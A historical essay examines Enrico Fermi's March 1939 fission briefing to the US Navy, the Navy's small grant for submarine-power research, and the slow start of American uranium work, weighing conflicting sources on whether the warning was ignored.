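# Fermi's March 1939 fission briefing to the US Navy and its use as an example of an ignored warning

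## What did Fermi tell the Navy in March 1939, and how sure was he?

On 17 March 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi spoke for a little over an hour to officers and scientists at the Navy Department in Washington. Fermi had won the 1938 Nobel Prize for physics, had left Fascist Italy with his family, and had been working at Columbia University in New York since January. He spoke about fission, in which a heavy atomic nucleus, here uranium, absorbs a neutron and splits, releasing a large amount of energy. Chemists in Berlin had discovered it three months before. Fermi told the meeting that fission might be used to produce power or to make a bomb.

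Fermi's briefing to the Navy in March 1939 was the first time a scientist had approached the United States government about fission. American aircraft dropped two fission bombs on Japan in August 1945, and the briefing has since become a familiar example of a warning that officials ignored. People who warn about advanced AI sometimes draw the parallel. Whether it is a good example depends on what the officers heard that day, which in turn depended on what physicists knew in mid-March 1939. They knew much less than hindsight suggests.

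### What physicists knew, and what they did not

When a uranium nucleus splits, the two fragments hold more neutrons than stable nuclei of their size, and they release some of the surplus. Each released neutron can split another nucleus. If the neutrons from one fission cause at least one more fission, the reaction sustains itself or grows. Physicists call this a chain reaction.

If each fission causes two more, one fission leads to two, then four, then eight. The 80th doubling produces 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, fissions, bringing the total to about 2.4 × 10²⁴. That is roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that slow neutrons split readily, which contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴. In the chapter *Statement Of The Problem* of the US government's 1945 history of the bomb project, the physicist Henry Smyth equates the energy released by splitting a kilogram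 to that of about 20,000 short tons of TNT. Half of that energy comes out in the last doubling. If the material blows itself apart ten doublings too early, the yield drops about a thousandfold, to some 20 tons, so a bomb needs a reaction that builds up extremely fast.

The doubling happens only if enough neutrons cause fissions. A neutron inside a lump of uranium can instead escape through the surface, or be absorbed by an impurity or by a uranium nucleus that does not split. Escape depends on the lump's surface area, which grows as the square of its radius, while fission happens throughout the volume, which grows as the cube. A bigger lump therefore loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface. Below a certain size, called the critical size, a chain reaction cannot keep going.

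The speed of the neutrons matters too. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons of intermediate speed without splitting. Fission neutrons start out fast and pass through that range as they slow down. One remedy is to mix the uranium with a light material that slows the neutrons quickly, which suits a steady, controllable reaction. Another is isotope separation, which uses uranium-235's slightly lower mass to increase its share. With most of the uranium-238 removed, fast neutrons might sustain the kind of chain reaction a bomb needs without being slowed first.

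By the middle of March the physicists at Columbia had answered the first and decisive question, whether a splitting nucleus releases neutrons. A group there had confirmed fission on 25 January, and the American Institute of Physics' timeline *Nuclear fission* says Fermi began work on neutron production at about the same time, with his colleague John Dunning and the graduate student Herbert Anderson. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend, rented a gram of radium and had a block of beryllium sent from England. Radium inside beryllium gives off slow neutrons. On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn put uranium next to this source and looked for fast neutrons, which could only have come from fission. They saw them within an afternoon. Fermi's group borrowed the source and saw them too, in an experiment of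 quite different design. By 13 March, four days before the Navy meeting, Szilard was drafting a paper, *Instantaneous emission of fast neutrons in the interaction of slow neutrons* (1939).

Almost everything after that was uncertain, even the number of neutrons released per fission. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) report in *Nuclear Fission*, their history of how people reacted to the discovery, that measurements that spring in New York and Paris gave 2 or 3.5. The true value is about 2.5. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had argued in February that uranium-235 was the isotope that slow neutrons split, but it took a year for anyone to separate enough of it to check.

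Nobody knew whether natural uranium would sustain a chain reaction. Fermi, Szilard and Anderson spent the spring testing uranium in water and believed for a while that they had shown it would work. Then the physicist George Placzek visited and told them they were wrong, because the water absorbed too many neutrons and, with less water, the uranium would absorb more of them. Nobody knew whether fast neutrons could carry a chain reaction either. In a *Memorandum* (1939) of 23 April, Szilard proposed an experiment to find out, and in another, of 15 August, he still called it an "open question".

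Guesses about the size of a bomb varied widely. In February the Berkeley physicist Robert Oppenheimer speculated that a ten-centimetre cube of a uranium compound might blow itself up. By the summer of 1940, according to Smyth, the usual range for the critical size was one to a hundred kilograms of uranium-235, and the true figure was still quite possibly too large to be practical. Separating uranium-235 looked even harder. In 1940 hydrogen was the only element whose isotopes anyone had separated on a large scale, and its two isotopes differ in mass by a factor of two, while uranium's differ by little more than one per cent. The whole country had by then produced a few grams of uranium metal.

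### The letter and the meeting

According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, the first approach to the Navy began soon after the neutron results, when he, Fermi and the Princeton physicist Eugene Wigner met in the office of George Pegram, head of the physics department at Columbia. Wigner said that the matter was too serious for them to handle alone and that they had to inform the government. He offered to call Charles Edison, then Assistant Secretary of the Navy, and told him that Fermi would be in Washington the next day and would be glad to explain certain matters of possible interest.

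Pegram wrote to Admiral Stanford C. Hooper. The archivist Ahern (2003), who reconstructed the Navy's early nuclear work from its files, dates the letter to 16 March. Pegram raised the possibility that uranium might release a million times as much energy per pound as any known explosive. That ratio was, if anything, too low, since Smyth's later figure for a kilogram of uranium-235 works out at about eighteen million if every atom splits. But Pegram also told Hooper that he thought the chance was small. He said that he, Fermi and Szilard nevertheless agreed the possibility should be examined, and he vouched for Fermi, writing that there was "no man more competent in this field of nuclear physics".

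Accounts of these two days disagree on several points. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, writes that Pegram telephoned the Navy Department and doesn't mention a letter. Both can be true, since a letter dated the 16th could hardly have arranged a meeting in another city on the 17th without a call. Ahern gives Hooper's title as director of the Technical Division in the Office of the Chief of Naval Operations, while Badash and colleagues call him technical assistant to the Chief. *The Committee on Uranium, 1939*, a classroom page from SHiPS, reports that Fermi met the Undersecretary of the Navy on 16 March. This is hard to credit, because that office did not exist until 1940. The confusion may go back to Wigner's call to Edison.

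The meeting took place in the Navy Department building on Constitution Avenue. According to Ahern, the attendees came from the Navy's bureaus of Engineering, Ordnance, and Construction and Repair, the Army's Ordnance Department, and the Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) in Washington. The NRL's representative was Ross Gunn, a physicist who wanted a better engine for submarines and saw a way to get one in Fermi's talk.

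It is unclear whether Hooper was there. Ahern lists the audience by bureau, not by name, and Hooper's own office is not on the list, though a list of guests might easily omit the host. The only account that places him there is a newspaper column, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Maestro Fermi* (2016), in which a desk officer announces Fermi to Hooper with an ethnic slur for Italians. The Fermi biographers Hoerlin and Segrè (2016), in *Refugee today may be patriot in the future*, tell the same story without naming the admiral, and say that Fermi overheard the remark. If so, the story must have come from Fermi, but neither account cites a witness or a document, and both date from 77 years after the event. The story may be true, but it is not good evidence about why the Navy acted as it did.

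There is slightly better evidence that someone in the room wondered about Fermi himself. Szilard heard from Merle Tuve, a physicist at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, that Gunn had telephoned after the meeting to ask what kind of man Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist. Szilard's account is third-hand, but it identifies everyone who passed the story on.

Our knowledge of what Fermi said about the physics comes mainly from Smyth, who wrote six years later. According to Smyth, Fermi suggested that slow neutrons might give a controllable reaction and fast neutrons an explosive one, and added that the available data might be insufficient for accurate predictions. Ahern's summary covers much the same ground in a different order, going from the discovery itself to a possible bomb and then to fission as a source of power. So Fermi did plainly mention the bomb to people who worked on weapons.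 Hoerlin and Segrè describe the errand as a warning about the danger of the Nazis developing nuclear weapons. Szilard and Wigner certainly had that danger in mind, but neither Smyth nor Ahern says that Fermi mentioned Germany at the meeting.

### How sure Fermi was

The best-known evidence about Fermi's state of mind is a conversation from about six weeks earlier. Around the beginning of February, Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to tell Fermi that they ought to keep quiet about fission because it probably emitted neutrons, which might make a chain reaction possible, and a chain reaction might lead to bombs. Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi then went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that uranium emitted neutrons and that one could then make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what he meant by remote. "Well,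 10 per cent," said Fermi. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it, and that if he had pneumonia and a doctor told him he had a ten per cent chance of dying, he would get excited.

All of this comes from Szilard, who told it about twenty years later. An unedited transcript of his recollections, *America 1938 through November 1940*, has the exchange in nearly the same words, so no editor improved the story, but both versions rely on Szilard's memory. "Nuts!" may have been a response to the secrecy as much as to the physics, which is how Badash and colleagues read it.

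More important is what the ten per cent was ten per cent *of*. It was not the chance of a bomb. As Szilard reports it, Fermi had two steps in mind, neutrons and then a chain reaction. If the figure covered both, then

P(neutrons) × P(chain reaction, given neutrons) = 0.1

and the experiments of March, which settled the first factor, should have pushed Fermi's figure up. Had he thought the neutrons an even bet, for instance, he ought now to have put a chain reaction at 20 per cent. If he meant only the neutrons, the number was simply out of date by the time he went to Washington. In either case a bomb needed further things to go right: a reaction with fast neutrons, enough separated uranium-235, and some way of setting it off before it blew apart. One cannot get Fermi's odds on a bomb in March out of this conversation, and quoting "ten per cent" as though he had offered it to the Navy is a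 mistake.

Szilard said of the exchange that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking every precaution. They disagreed about how to act under uncertainty, and could have done so even if they had agreed exactly on the odds. Fermi's habit is sound for a physicist talking to other physicists, because it guards against announcing things that turn out to be false. Rabi's point about pneumonia is that the habit works badly when the unlikely outcome is a disaster.

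By about the time of the briefing, Fermi had come to take the matter seriously enough to hold back a paper, but only until he learned that a competitor was publishing. Szilard remembered meeting him in Washington with the physicist Edward Teller to argue over whether to publish the neutron results. Szilard and Teller wanted to hold them back, and Fermi wanted to publish but agreed to go along with the majority. While they were there, they learned that a Paris group had sent its own neutron results to *Nature*, and Fermi said that they should now publish everything. Szilard had forgotten what else had brought Fermi to Washington, but it was very likely the Navy briefing, because *Nature* printed the Paris results on 18 March.

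Two further quotations make Fermi sound even more doubtful, but both need care. Wakelin (1960), in *The Development of Nuclear Propulsion in the Navy*, says that Fermi told the 1939 meeting that nobody had yet demonstrated a chain reaction in uranium, and that he encouraged a "wait-and-see" attitude. Wakelin then quotes Fermi as explaining, several years later, that in March 1939 "there was little likelihood of an atomic bomb" and little proof that the physicists were not chasing a chimera. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute includes both quotations, but its text is so close to Wakelin's that the two count as one source. Neither gives a source for the quotations. Wakelin was an Assistant Secretary of the Navy giving a speech in praise of the Navy's prudence, and an account of Fermi advising the Navy to wait supported his argument.

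Still, though Fermi probably did not use the words "wait and see", the officers surely came away with a similar message. In Smyth's version, written much closer to the event, Fermi cautions that the data might be too thin. Szilard, who had no wish to excuse the Navy, says that Fermi told the story "in his cautious way". Badash and colleagues count Fermi among the scientists who were playing down the chance of a dramatic explosion to the press that same month.

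Other physicists' estimates from the same weeks suggest that Fermi was not unusually timid. Bohr discussed the question at Princeton with Wigner, Placzek, John Wheeler and others, and concluded that a bomb was out of reach because nobody could expect to separate enough uranium-235. "It would take the entire efforts of a country," he said. He was about right on the effort, but did not foresee that a country would make it. Badash and colleagues date the discussion to 16 April, though Wheeler elsewhere gave the date as 16 March, the day of Pegram's letter. Bohr did not doubt that the separated uranium could explode. At a meeting of the American Physical Society at the end of April, he insisted that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could in theory destroy the area around a laboratory for miles.

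Even Szilard, the most alarmed of them, did not foresee the weapon that was eventually built. On 31 March he wrote to the physicist Victor Weisskopf that a fast-neutron bomb would very likely be too heavy for an aeroplane, though a boat could carry it and the explosion might be beyond imagination. If Szilard had given the briefing, he would have spoken with much more urgency and probably mentioned Germany, but he could not honestly have told the officers much more about the physics than Fermi did.

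So the warning was real but weak. Its strongest part was a Nobel laureate's word that uranium might offer a millionfold gain over any explosive. But the man who wrote Fermi's letter of introduction thought this unlikely, and Fermi himself described two possibilities that nobody had demonstrated and said he might not have the data to predict either. Fermi doesn't give the officers odds or a date, mention a rival who might get there first, or ask for money or a decision in any of these accounts. The officers could have read about uranium's explosive possibilities in *Science News Letter* on 11 February, or in the *New York Times* at the beginning of March.

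Fermi did not press the point afterwards either. In *Becoming better acquainted with Fermi*, a 1996 recording, Teller recalled that when he asked Fermi for help in the autumn of 1939, Fermi said he had been to the Navy and wanted nothing more to do with it. Teller's dates in the recording are inconsistent, and he also says that Fermi told him what to say in his place. An officer who left the 17 March briefing thinking that a bomb was conceivable, but probably years off and quite possibly impossible, would have understood Fermi correctly.

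## What did the Navy do after the briefing?

Smyth writes in a single sentence that the "only outcome" of Fermi's conference was that the Navy expressed interest and asked to be kept informed. Szilard writes in *The Intellectual Migration* that "nothing came of this first approach." Anyone with only these two accounts would conclude that no one in the audience acted on what Fermi told them.

Three days after the briefing, Gunn and the director of the NRL, Captain Hollis Cooley, went to see Admiral Harold Bowen, head of the Navy's Bureau of Engineering. According to Ahern, they described what a nuclear submarine might be able to do, asked for $1,500 to start research on uranium, and left with the money. The work began within a week. Popular accounts usually begin the story of official American interest in fission with Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, which Roosevelt received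 almost seven months later.

Badash and colleagues also report the $1,500, as does *Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974). So "only outcome" is wrong, though understandable. Smyth was telling the story of the bomb project, which went from Columbia through Roosevelt's Uranium Committee to the Army, and he had served on that committee's successor. Most of the Navy's research took place outside that project. His sentence is a fair description of what the Columbia physicists got from the Navy in 1939.

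### An engine that needs no oxygen

Submarines in the 1930s spent most of their time on the surface because their diesel engines needed air. Under water they ran on batteries, which they had to surface to recharge. Gunn's division at the NRL had been looking for a better power source since early in the decade. It had considered fuel cells, a steam turbine running on hydrogen peroxide and alcohol, and closed-cycle diesels, but all of them required the boat to carry its own oxygen. Fission produces heat without burning anything, so a controlled chain reaction could make steam for a turbine for as long as the uranium lasted, without the submarine having to surface for air.

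Gunn most likely got this idea from the news of fission in January 1939, and Fermi's briefing in March gave him something to take to an admiral. According to Hewlett and Duncan, Gunn telephoned Tuve at the Carnegie Institution as soon as he heard reports of the January conference in Washington where Bohr and Fermi announced fission, but went to Bowen only after Fermi's visit in March. Ahern attributes the delay to Gunn's division, which discussed nuclear power many times but decided not to take a programme to the Navy's bureau chiefs until it had significant data. Bovey, in *S&T in the Naval Reactors Program, 1949-1959*, writes instead that Gunn heard the announcement in person and asked Bowen for money a few days later, which would mean the briefing had nothing to do with the grant. But Bovey has probably merged two events. If Gunn had heard Fermi speak in January, he would have had less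 reason to ring Tuve in March and ask who Fermi was.

Badash and colleagues call Bowen the director of the NRL and say that he recommended the grant to the Bureau of Engineering. But in March 1939 he was running that bureau, which was responsible for the laboratory, and he took over the NRL itself only later, according to Ahern, Hewlett and Duncan, and the U.S. Naval Institute article.

It is harder to say where the $1,500 went. Ahern writes as though the NRL kept it. Hewlett and Duncan say that Gunn allotted it to Tuve's group at the Carnegie Institution, a private research body, for studies of fission. In Badash and colleagues' version, the bureau offered the money to the Carnegie Institution, which declined it for reasons of internal policy but agreed to do the work. These accounts fit together if Bowen approved the money for Gunn's programme, Gunn meant it for Tuve, and Tuve's employers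 turned it down. Badash and colleagues cite a letter that Tuve wrote to Szilard on 27 March, only a week after Gunn saw Bowen. Ahern also mentions that the Carnegie Institution's later work on isotope separation began "as a public service", which sounds like the same policy. None of these historians says what became of the $1,500 afterwards. (The U.S. Naval Institute article puts the sum at $2,000, but nobody else does.)

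The sum was small, less than Szilard had borrowed from his inventor friend. Hewlett and Duncan say it was the best Bowen could do.

Gunn explained his reasoning in a memorandum of 1 June 1939, the Navy's first official paper on nuclear propulsion. He wrote that uranium could heat a steam plant without any oxygen on board, but that someone would first have to find a way to obtain uranium-235. Gunn was as unsure as Fermi that a chain reaction was possible, and he thought this was a reason to investigate quickly. If the method worked, it would greatly change the laboratory's programme. If it did not, it was "of utmost importance to determine this fact at the earliest practicable date".

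He was not trying to build a bomb. He said the NRL had expected that once it solved the power problem, "the bomb application would automatically come out" with very little extra work. This was partly right, since both uses required isotope separation. But a bomb needs much purer uranium-235 than an engine does, and the method Gunn's laboratory eventually chose could not produce that purity on its own.

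### From uranium hexafluoride to S-50

Separating uranium isotopes requires uranium in a form that flows. Uranium hexafluoride becomes a gas at moderate heat and a liquid under pressure. It also helps that natural fluorine has only one isotope, so any difference in mass between two molecules must come from the uranium. That difference is less than one per cent (349 atomic mass units against 352).

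R. R. Miller of the NRL and T. D. O'Brien of the University of Maryland started making the compound in April 1939. They passed fluorine gas over a powdered alloy of uranium and nickel, which was expensive and laborious to make, and took nine months to produce pure samples weighing a few grams. Philip Abelson, a physicist who joined the Carnegie Institution that August, later needed over a kilogram for his experiments. He worked out a simpler process that started from a common uranium salt, and by July 1941 he was making nearly a kilogram a day.

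Abelson had started on the problem after Gunn visited him in July 1940 with a review of all the known methods of isotope separation and asked whether any looked promising. Abelson picked thermal diffusion in a liquid. His apparatus was a tall column of nested pipes. Steam heated the innermost pipe, water cooled the outermost, and liquid uranium hexafluoride filled the narrow gap between. The lighter molecules tend to drift towards the hot wall, where the liquid is less dense and rises, while the heavier ones drift towards the cold wall and sink. Uranium-235 therefore collects very slowly at the top.

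Thermal diffusion was not an obvious choice, because four American laboratories had tried it with gases and measured no separation. Abelson's first columns did work, and he found that the results depended mainly on the gap width and the temperature difference. The columns had almost no moving parts and were cheap to build, but they used enormous amounts of steam. In June 1941 Abelson moved to the NRL as a Navy employee, and the laboratory started work on a pilot plant with 36-foot columns.

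That summer the Navy began to lose its place in the government's uranium work. Vannevar Bush, who ran the country's wartime research, reorganised the Uranium Committee and removed its military members, including Gunn. Roosevelt then gave the job of building the bomb to the Army, whose programme became the Manhattan Project, and told Bush to keep the Navy out. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, visited the NRL's columns in December 1942 and decided they needed too much steam. In late 1943 his organisation had the War Production Board withhold uranium hexafluoride from the NRL, although Abelson had devised the method for producing it. Gunn and Abelson continued their work anyway and started building a plant of 100 columns at the Philadelphia Navy Yard.

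The Army came back in 1944, when its own separation plants were in trouble. Oppenheimer, by then head of the weapon laboratory at Los Alamos, realised that Abelson's columns could enrich uranium slightly before it went to the other plants, which would then finish sooner. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Navy in the Manhattan Project* (2017), Groves later counted the failure to see this earlier among his greatest regrets of the operation. He took the Navy's blueprints in June 1944 and built a copy with 2,100 columns, called S-50, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The first columns were ready by mid-September.

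Estimates of how much this helped vary by source. Hewlett and Duncan say that S-50 brought forward the first delivery of uranium-235 to Los Alamos by about a week. Abelson reported in 1946 that Manhattan Project officials put the gain at eight days or more. Gunn and Bowen, who felt that the Army had robbed them of credit, were still debating in 1957 whether it was one year or two. A week is by far the most believable figure. Fermi's briefing got the NRL started early, but it would be too generous to credit it with the whole week, since Gunn did not set Abelson to work on separation until sixteen months later, when Roosevelt already had a committee on uranium.

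### No contract for Columbia

None of this helped the people who had brought the matter to the Navy. In June 1939 Szilard met Gunn at a physics conference in Princeton and asked whether the Navy could pay for faster experiments at Columbia. On 10 July Gunn wrote to him that restrictions on government contracts for services made it "almost impossible" to reach any agreement that would really help. "I regret this situation but see no escape," he wrote, adding that the laboratory was anxious to cooperate in every other way. Szilard replied three days later that he was sorry to hear it (Gunn and Szilard, 1939).

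The contract rules were probably a real obstacle. Hewlett and Duncan report that Gunn thought the rules would have kept him from any large investigation even if he had had the funds, which he didn't. The federal government had spent little on research since the First World War, even for military purposes, and the NRL was a small laboratory that did mostly applied work. The rules can't have ruled out every arrangement, since the Bureau of Engineering had offered the Carnegie Institution $1,500 in March. But that was for a group across town led by a friend of Gunn's, while Szilard wanted a good deal more for a university in another city.

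Badash and colleagues suggest that the Navy may also have had less reason to look for a way round the rules because Fermi and Szilard were both foreigners. Gunn's question about whether Fermi was a Fascist makes this plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it, and Gunn's later conduct suggests otherwise. In June 1940, when both men were still foreigners, he wrote to Szilard for advice on mixing a gram of radium with beryllium, a mixture the Navy planned to lend to Columbia.

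Custom is a better explanation. Badash and colleagues point out that government money for university research was new and made both sides uneasy. Scientists feared for their independence, and officials doubted that paying for such work was proper or worthwhile. The president of the National Academy of Sciences still opposed it in 1945. The Carnegie Institution's refusal of the $1,500 shows the same unease among scientists. Habits changed quickly once Europe was at war and Washington had begun to mobilise its scientists. By the autumn of 1940, the chemist Harold Urey was working on isotope separation at Columbia under a Navy contract.

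### Fermi keeps his distance

Fermi did not realise that he had won Gunn over. According to Ahern, Fermi left the meeting feeling it had achieved little, although a Navy spokesman had told him that the service was anxious to keep in contact and would send people to see him at Columbia. Fermi did not attend the Uranium Committee's first meeting, on 21 October 1939.

Teller said that Fermi wanted nothing more to do with the Navy and sent him instead, which would explain Fermi's absence. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Early Government Support* (2014) says that Fermi refused to attend because of a dispute with the Navy Department. Nobody who describes the March meeting mentions a dispute, and the word seems to exaggerate Fermi's disappointment. Szilard also remembered Teller's role differently. In *The Intellectual Migration*, he says that he proposed Teller because Teller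 lived in Washington and could act as a go-between, and that Teller spoke first for himself and then for Tuve, who had recently discussed the matter with Fermi in New York. Szilard doesn't say that anyone invited Fermi.

The two memories are compatible, since Teller could have brought Fermi's views along with Tuve's. Teller is probably right that the Navy visit had put Fermi off, because Ahern's account of Fermi's mood in March agrees. But Fermi had other reasons to stay away. He had spent the summer in Michigan working on cosmic rays, and when Szilard wrote to him in July urging a large experiment with uranium and graphite, he answered so coolly that Szilard decided he was not taking the matter seriously. His reluctance did not last, and in April 1940 he attended the committee's next meeting, as did Admiral Bowen.

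### Was Fermi ignored?

The answer differs for the three things the Navy might have done: stay in contact, pay for research, or commit itself to a weapon.

The Navy stayed in contact but made little effort. None of the histories records the promised visit to Columbia, and in June it was Szilard who approached Gunn. Still, Gunn considered Szilard's request, answered it and kept the correspondence open.

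The Navy also paid for research within days of the briefing, which is the strongest evidence against the charge that it ignored Fermi. But it spent very little, the money was for work on a submarine engine, and none of it reached Fermi's own laboratory.

The Navy did nothing about a weapon. Hewlett and Duncan say that most of the Navy people at the briefing were thinking about a bomb while Gunn was thinking about submarines, yet Gunn is the only one known to have acted. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance and the Army's Ordnance Department, which were responsible for explosives, both had people at the briefing, but no history records either of them starting any work on uranium before Roosevelt set up his committee in October. In this sense the officers did fail to act on the warning. But Fermi had not asked them for a weapon programme, and in March 1939 he could not have told them how to begin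 one.

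## What later made governments act, and what did the slow start cost?

On 22 April 1939 a Paris group under the physicist Frédéric Joliot published a figure for the number of neutrons each fission releases. The figure was too high, but it suggested that there were enough for a chain reaction, and it got the attention of more senior officials in Britain and Germany than Fermi had reached in Washington. Within days, British ministers were asking whether to keep Belgium's uranium, mined in the Congo, out of German hands. German officials held a secret meeting on fission in Berlin on 29 April. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, writes that a secret project in the German war office followed immediately.

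Neither head start lasted, and the speed of a country's first response was a poor guide to whether it would finish a bomb. The British government decided against buying the Belgian stock. The physicist George Thomson got a ton of uranium oxide to experiment with but could not start a chain reaction in it, and by the autumn British interest had faded. Germany kept a project going throughout the war but never produced a bomb or even a working reactor. The Soviet Union also had an official programme from 1939, according to Ord, and cut it back when Germany invaded in 1941. The United States, whose Navy had provided $1,500 for research towards a submarine engine, built the bomb first.

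### Six thousand dollars

Belgian uranium also led Szilard to Einstein. In July 1939 Szilard worked out that graphite, a form of carbon, might slow neutrons without absorbing as many as water did. He and Wigner then began to worry that Germany would buy the Congo ore. According to *The Intellectual Migration*, they drove to Long Island to see Einstein because he knew the Queen of the Belgians and might write to her. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, told Szilard to go to the White House instead and offered to carry the letter himself.

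Einstein's letter is dated 2 August, but Sachs did not present it to Roosevelt until 11 October. OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, a US Department of Energy history, attributes the delay to Roosevelt's preoccupation with Europe. Szilard blamed Sachs, and by the end of September he was ready to look for another messenger. By then Germany had invaded Poland and Sachs still had the letter, so both explanations may be right.

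Einstein wrote that a bomb was conceivable, though less certain than a source of power, and that it might be too heavy for an aeroplane. He also pointed to signs of German interest. He asked for little, suggesting that Roosevelt choose someone to keep in touch with the physicists, watch the supply of ore and help find money from private donors. OSTI reports that Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about funds, but was persuaded at breakfast the next day. He set up the Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, with one Army and one Navy ordnance officer.

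In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Eugene Wigner’s Interview (1964)*, Wigner recalled that Szilard had at first not wanted to tell the government at all, for fear of red tape. When the committee met on 21 October, Szilard wanted the government's "blessing", which would help him raise funds from foundations, and did not intend to ask for money. But Teller passed on Tuve's opinion that nobody should spend more than $15,000, and Colonel Adamson of Army Ordnance asked how much the physicists needed. Szilard said about $2,000 for graphite, or perhaps $6,000 with the experiments that would follow.

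Adamson lectured them that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that in the end morale won wars. Wigner, the politest of the group, replied that in that case someone might take a second look at the Army's budget. Adamson told them they could have the money.

In *Getting funding for, and starting work on, a nuclear reactor*, a 1996 recording, Teller also remembered the lecture on morale, though he thought he had named the $6,000 himself. "I never lived it down," he said. Richard Roberts, a Carnegie physicist who came in Tuve's place, remembered a colonel who was unmoved by the idea of a 20-kiloton bomb because he had survived a similar explosion, perhaps at Halifax. The memoir *Richard Brooke Roberts* quotes this from his autobiography, along with his remark that $6,000 was "an enormous sum in those days". Szilard also estimated 20 kilotons that day,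 according to a passage by Richard Rhodes reproduced in *More (#2) from The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Rhodes adds that Szilard expected the bomb to be heavy because he was still thinking of natural uranium.

There was a sound reason to start small. Szilard (1939), in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, a memorandum he gave Briggs five days later, described a pile of about 100 tonnes of graphite with 10 to 20 tonnes of uranium oxide embedded in it. At his prices the materials would have cost up to $153,000. Whether the pile would work depended on how readily carbon absorbs slow neutrons, which nobody had measured well enough. If carbon absorbed too many, the pile would fail. If it absorbed almost none, Szilard expected everyone to favour going ahead. If the absorption fell in between, they would have to build the pile to find out. He advised Briggs that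 nobody need spend money on the large experiment until they had measured carbon's absorption.

Private money was no easier to get. A few days before the committee met, Szilard had asked the Union Carbon and Carbide Company to lend him about $2,000 worth of graphite. Its director of research said he was a gambling man himself but wasn't sure he could gamble with the stockholders' money. The company later offered only to sell the graphite.

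### Two years of small sums

The committee reported to Roosevelt on 1 November 1939. Smyth notes that the report mentioned both power and a bomb, and recommended getting 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. At Szilard's prices, the oxide alone would have cost about $250,000. The Army and Navy provided $6,000, which did not arrive until February 1940.

Szilard later found it incredible that nobody in the United States ran a single experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the following spring. The committee can be blamed for only about four of those months. In July, with Fermi away, Pegram had told Szilard that nothing useful could be done before the autumn. Fermi then kept working on cosmic rays while he waited for the graphite.

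In the spring of 1940, Fermi made his measurement and found, encouragingly, that carbon absorbed appreciably fewer neutrons than physicists had thought. By then experiments had also confirmed Bohr's argument that slow neutrons split uranium-235. Washington had also heard that much of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was working on uranium. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, this news gave the committee some momentum.

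In June 1940 Briggs called a meeting of advisers that included Fermi, Szilard and Wigner, and began by telling them that the group would dissolve when the meeting ended. According to Szilard, Briggs feared that if the government spent half a million dollars and no chain reaction followed, there would be a congressional investigation, and it would look bad to have relied on foreigners or new citizens. The advisers still recommended spending about $140,000. Columbia got a $40,000 contract in November, and Szilard says that uranium work stood still in the meantime.

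By November 1941 the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth a total of about $300,000. Smyth compares this with the budget of several million dollars for the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The old reluctance to pay universities for research therefore explains little of the low spending on uranium by this point. Officials were now spending freely on science that they expected to matter in the war, and they doubted that uranium would. Briggs was also poorly placed to change their minds. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Lyman Briggs* describes him as in ill health and having difficulty securing the funds that physicists wanted.

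### How many kilograms?

In March 1940 two refugee physicists at Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out how much pure uranium-235 would sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons. They were free to think about uranium partly because, as enemy aliens, they could not work on radar.

The calculation is short. A neutron travels an average distance

λ = 1/(nσ)

before it causes a fission, where n is the number of nuclei in a cubic centimetre and σ is the effective target area of each nucleus. Frisch and Peierls had no measurement of σ for fast neutrons, so they assumed 10⁻²³ square centimetres. With n at about 3.8 × 10²², λ comes to 2.6 centimetres. They found that the critical radius was about 0.8 of this, or 2.1 centimetres, which gives a sphere weighing some 600 grams.

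Their σ was much too large, which made their estimate of the mass far too small because the mass grows as the cube of λ. A bare sphere of uranium-235 needs about 50 kilograms, not 600 grams, but an aeroplane can easily carry either. Someone could reasonably leave the bomb for after the war only if they expected it to need tons of uranium rather than kilograms.

Fermi mentioned fast neutrons to the Navy in March 1939, and Bohr talked about an explosion in pure uranium-235 that April, but the Americans seem not to have put the two ideas together and worked out the size of a bomb. Ord goes a little too far when he writes that the American programme did not consider a fast-neutron bomb of uranium-235 for two years, until the British told them about it.

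A review from May 1941 supports Ord on the main point. A National Academy of Sciences committee under the physicist Arthur Compton wrote it after Briggs asked for an impartial opinion. The committee urged a much stronger effort, but mainly towards a controlled chain reaction. It listed three military uses: radioactive material to scatter from aircraft, power for ships and submarines, and bombs. It described the chain reaction in terms of slow neutrons and thought that bombs could "hardly be anticipated before 1945".

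In Britain, meanwhile, the MAUD committee had spent over a year checking the Birmingham calculation. In its July 1941 report, the committee estimated that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of uranium-235 and explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the first could be ready by the end of 1943.

Briggs certainly lost time over the MAUD report, but he was not its only route to American officials. Smyth records that Vannevar Bush and his colleague James Conant saw a draft informally that same summer. In the usual account, which Ord also gives, Briggs filed the report away and did not show it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied, discovered what Briggs had done, and took the news directly to Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley. Oliphant's main contribution was probably to spur on Lawrence, who joined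 Compton in September in pressing Conant for a bigger effort.

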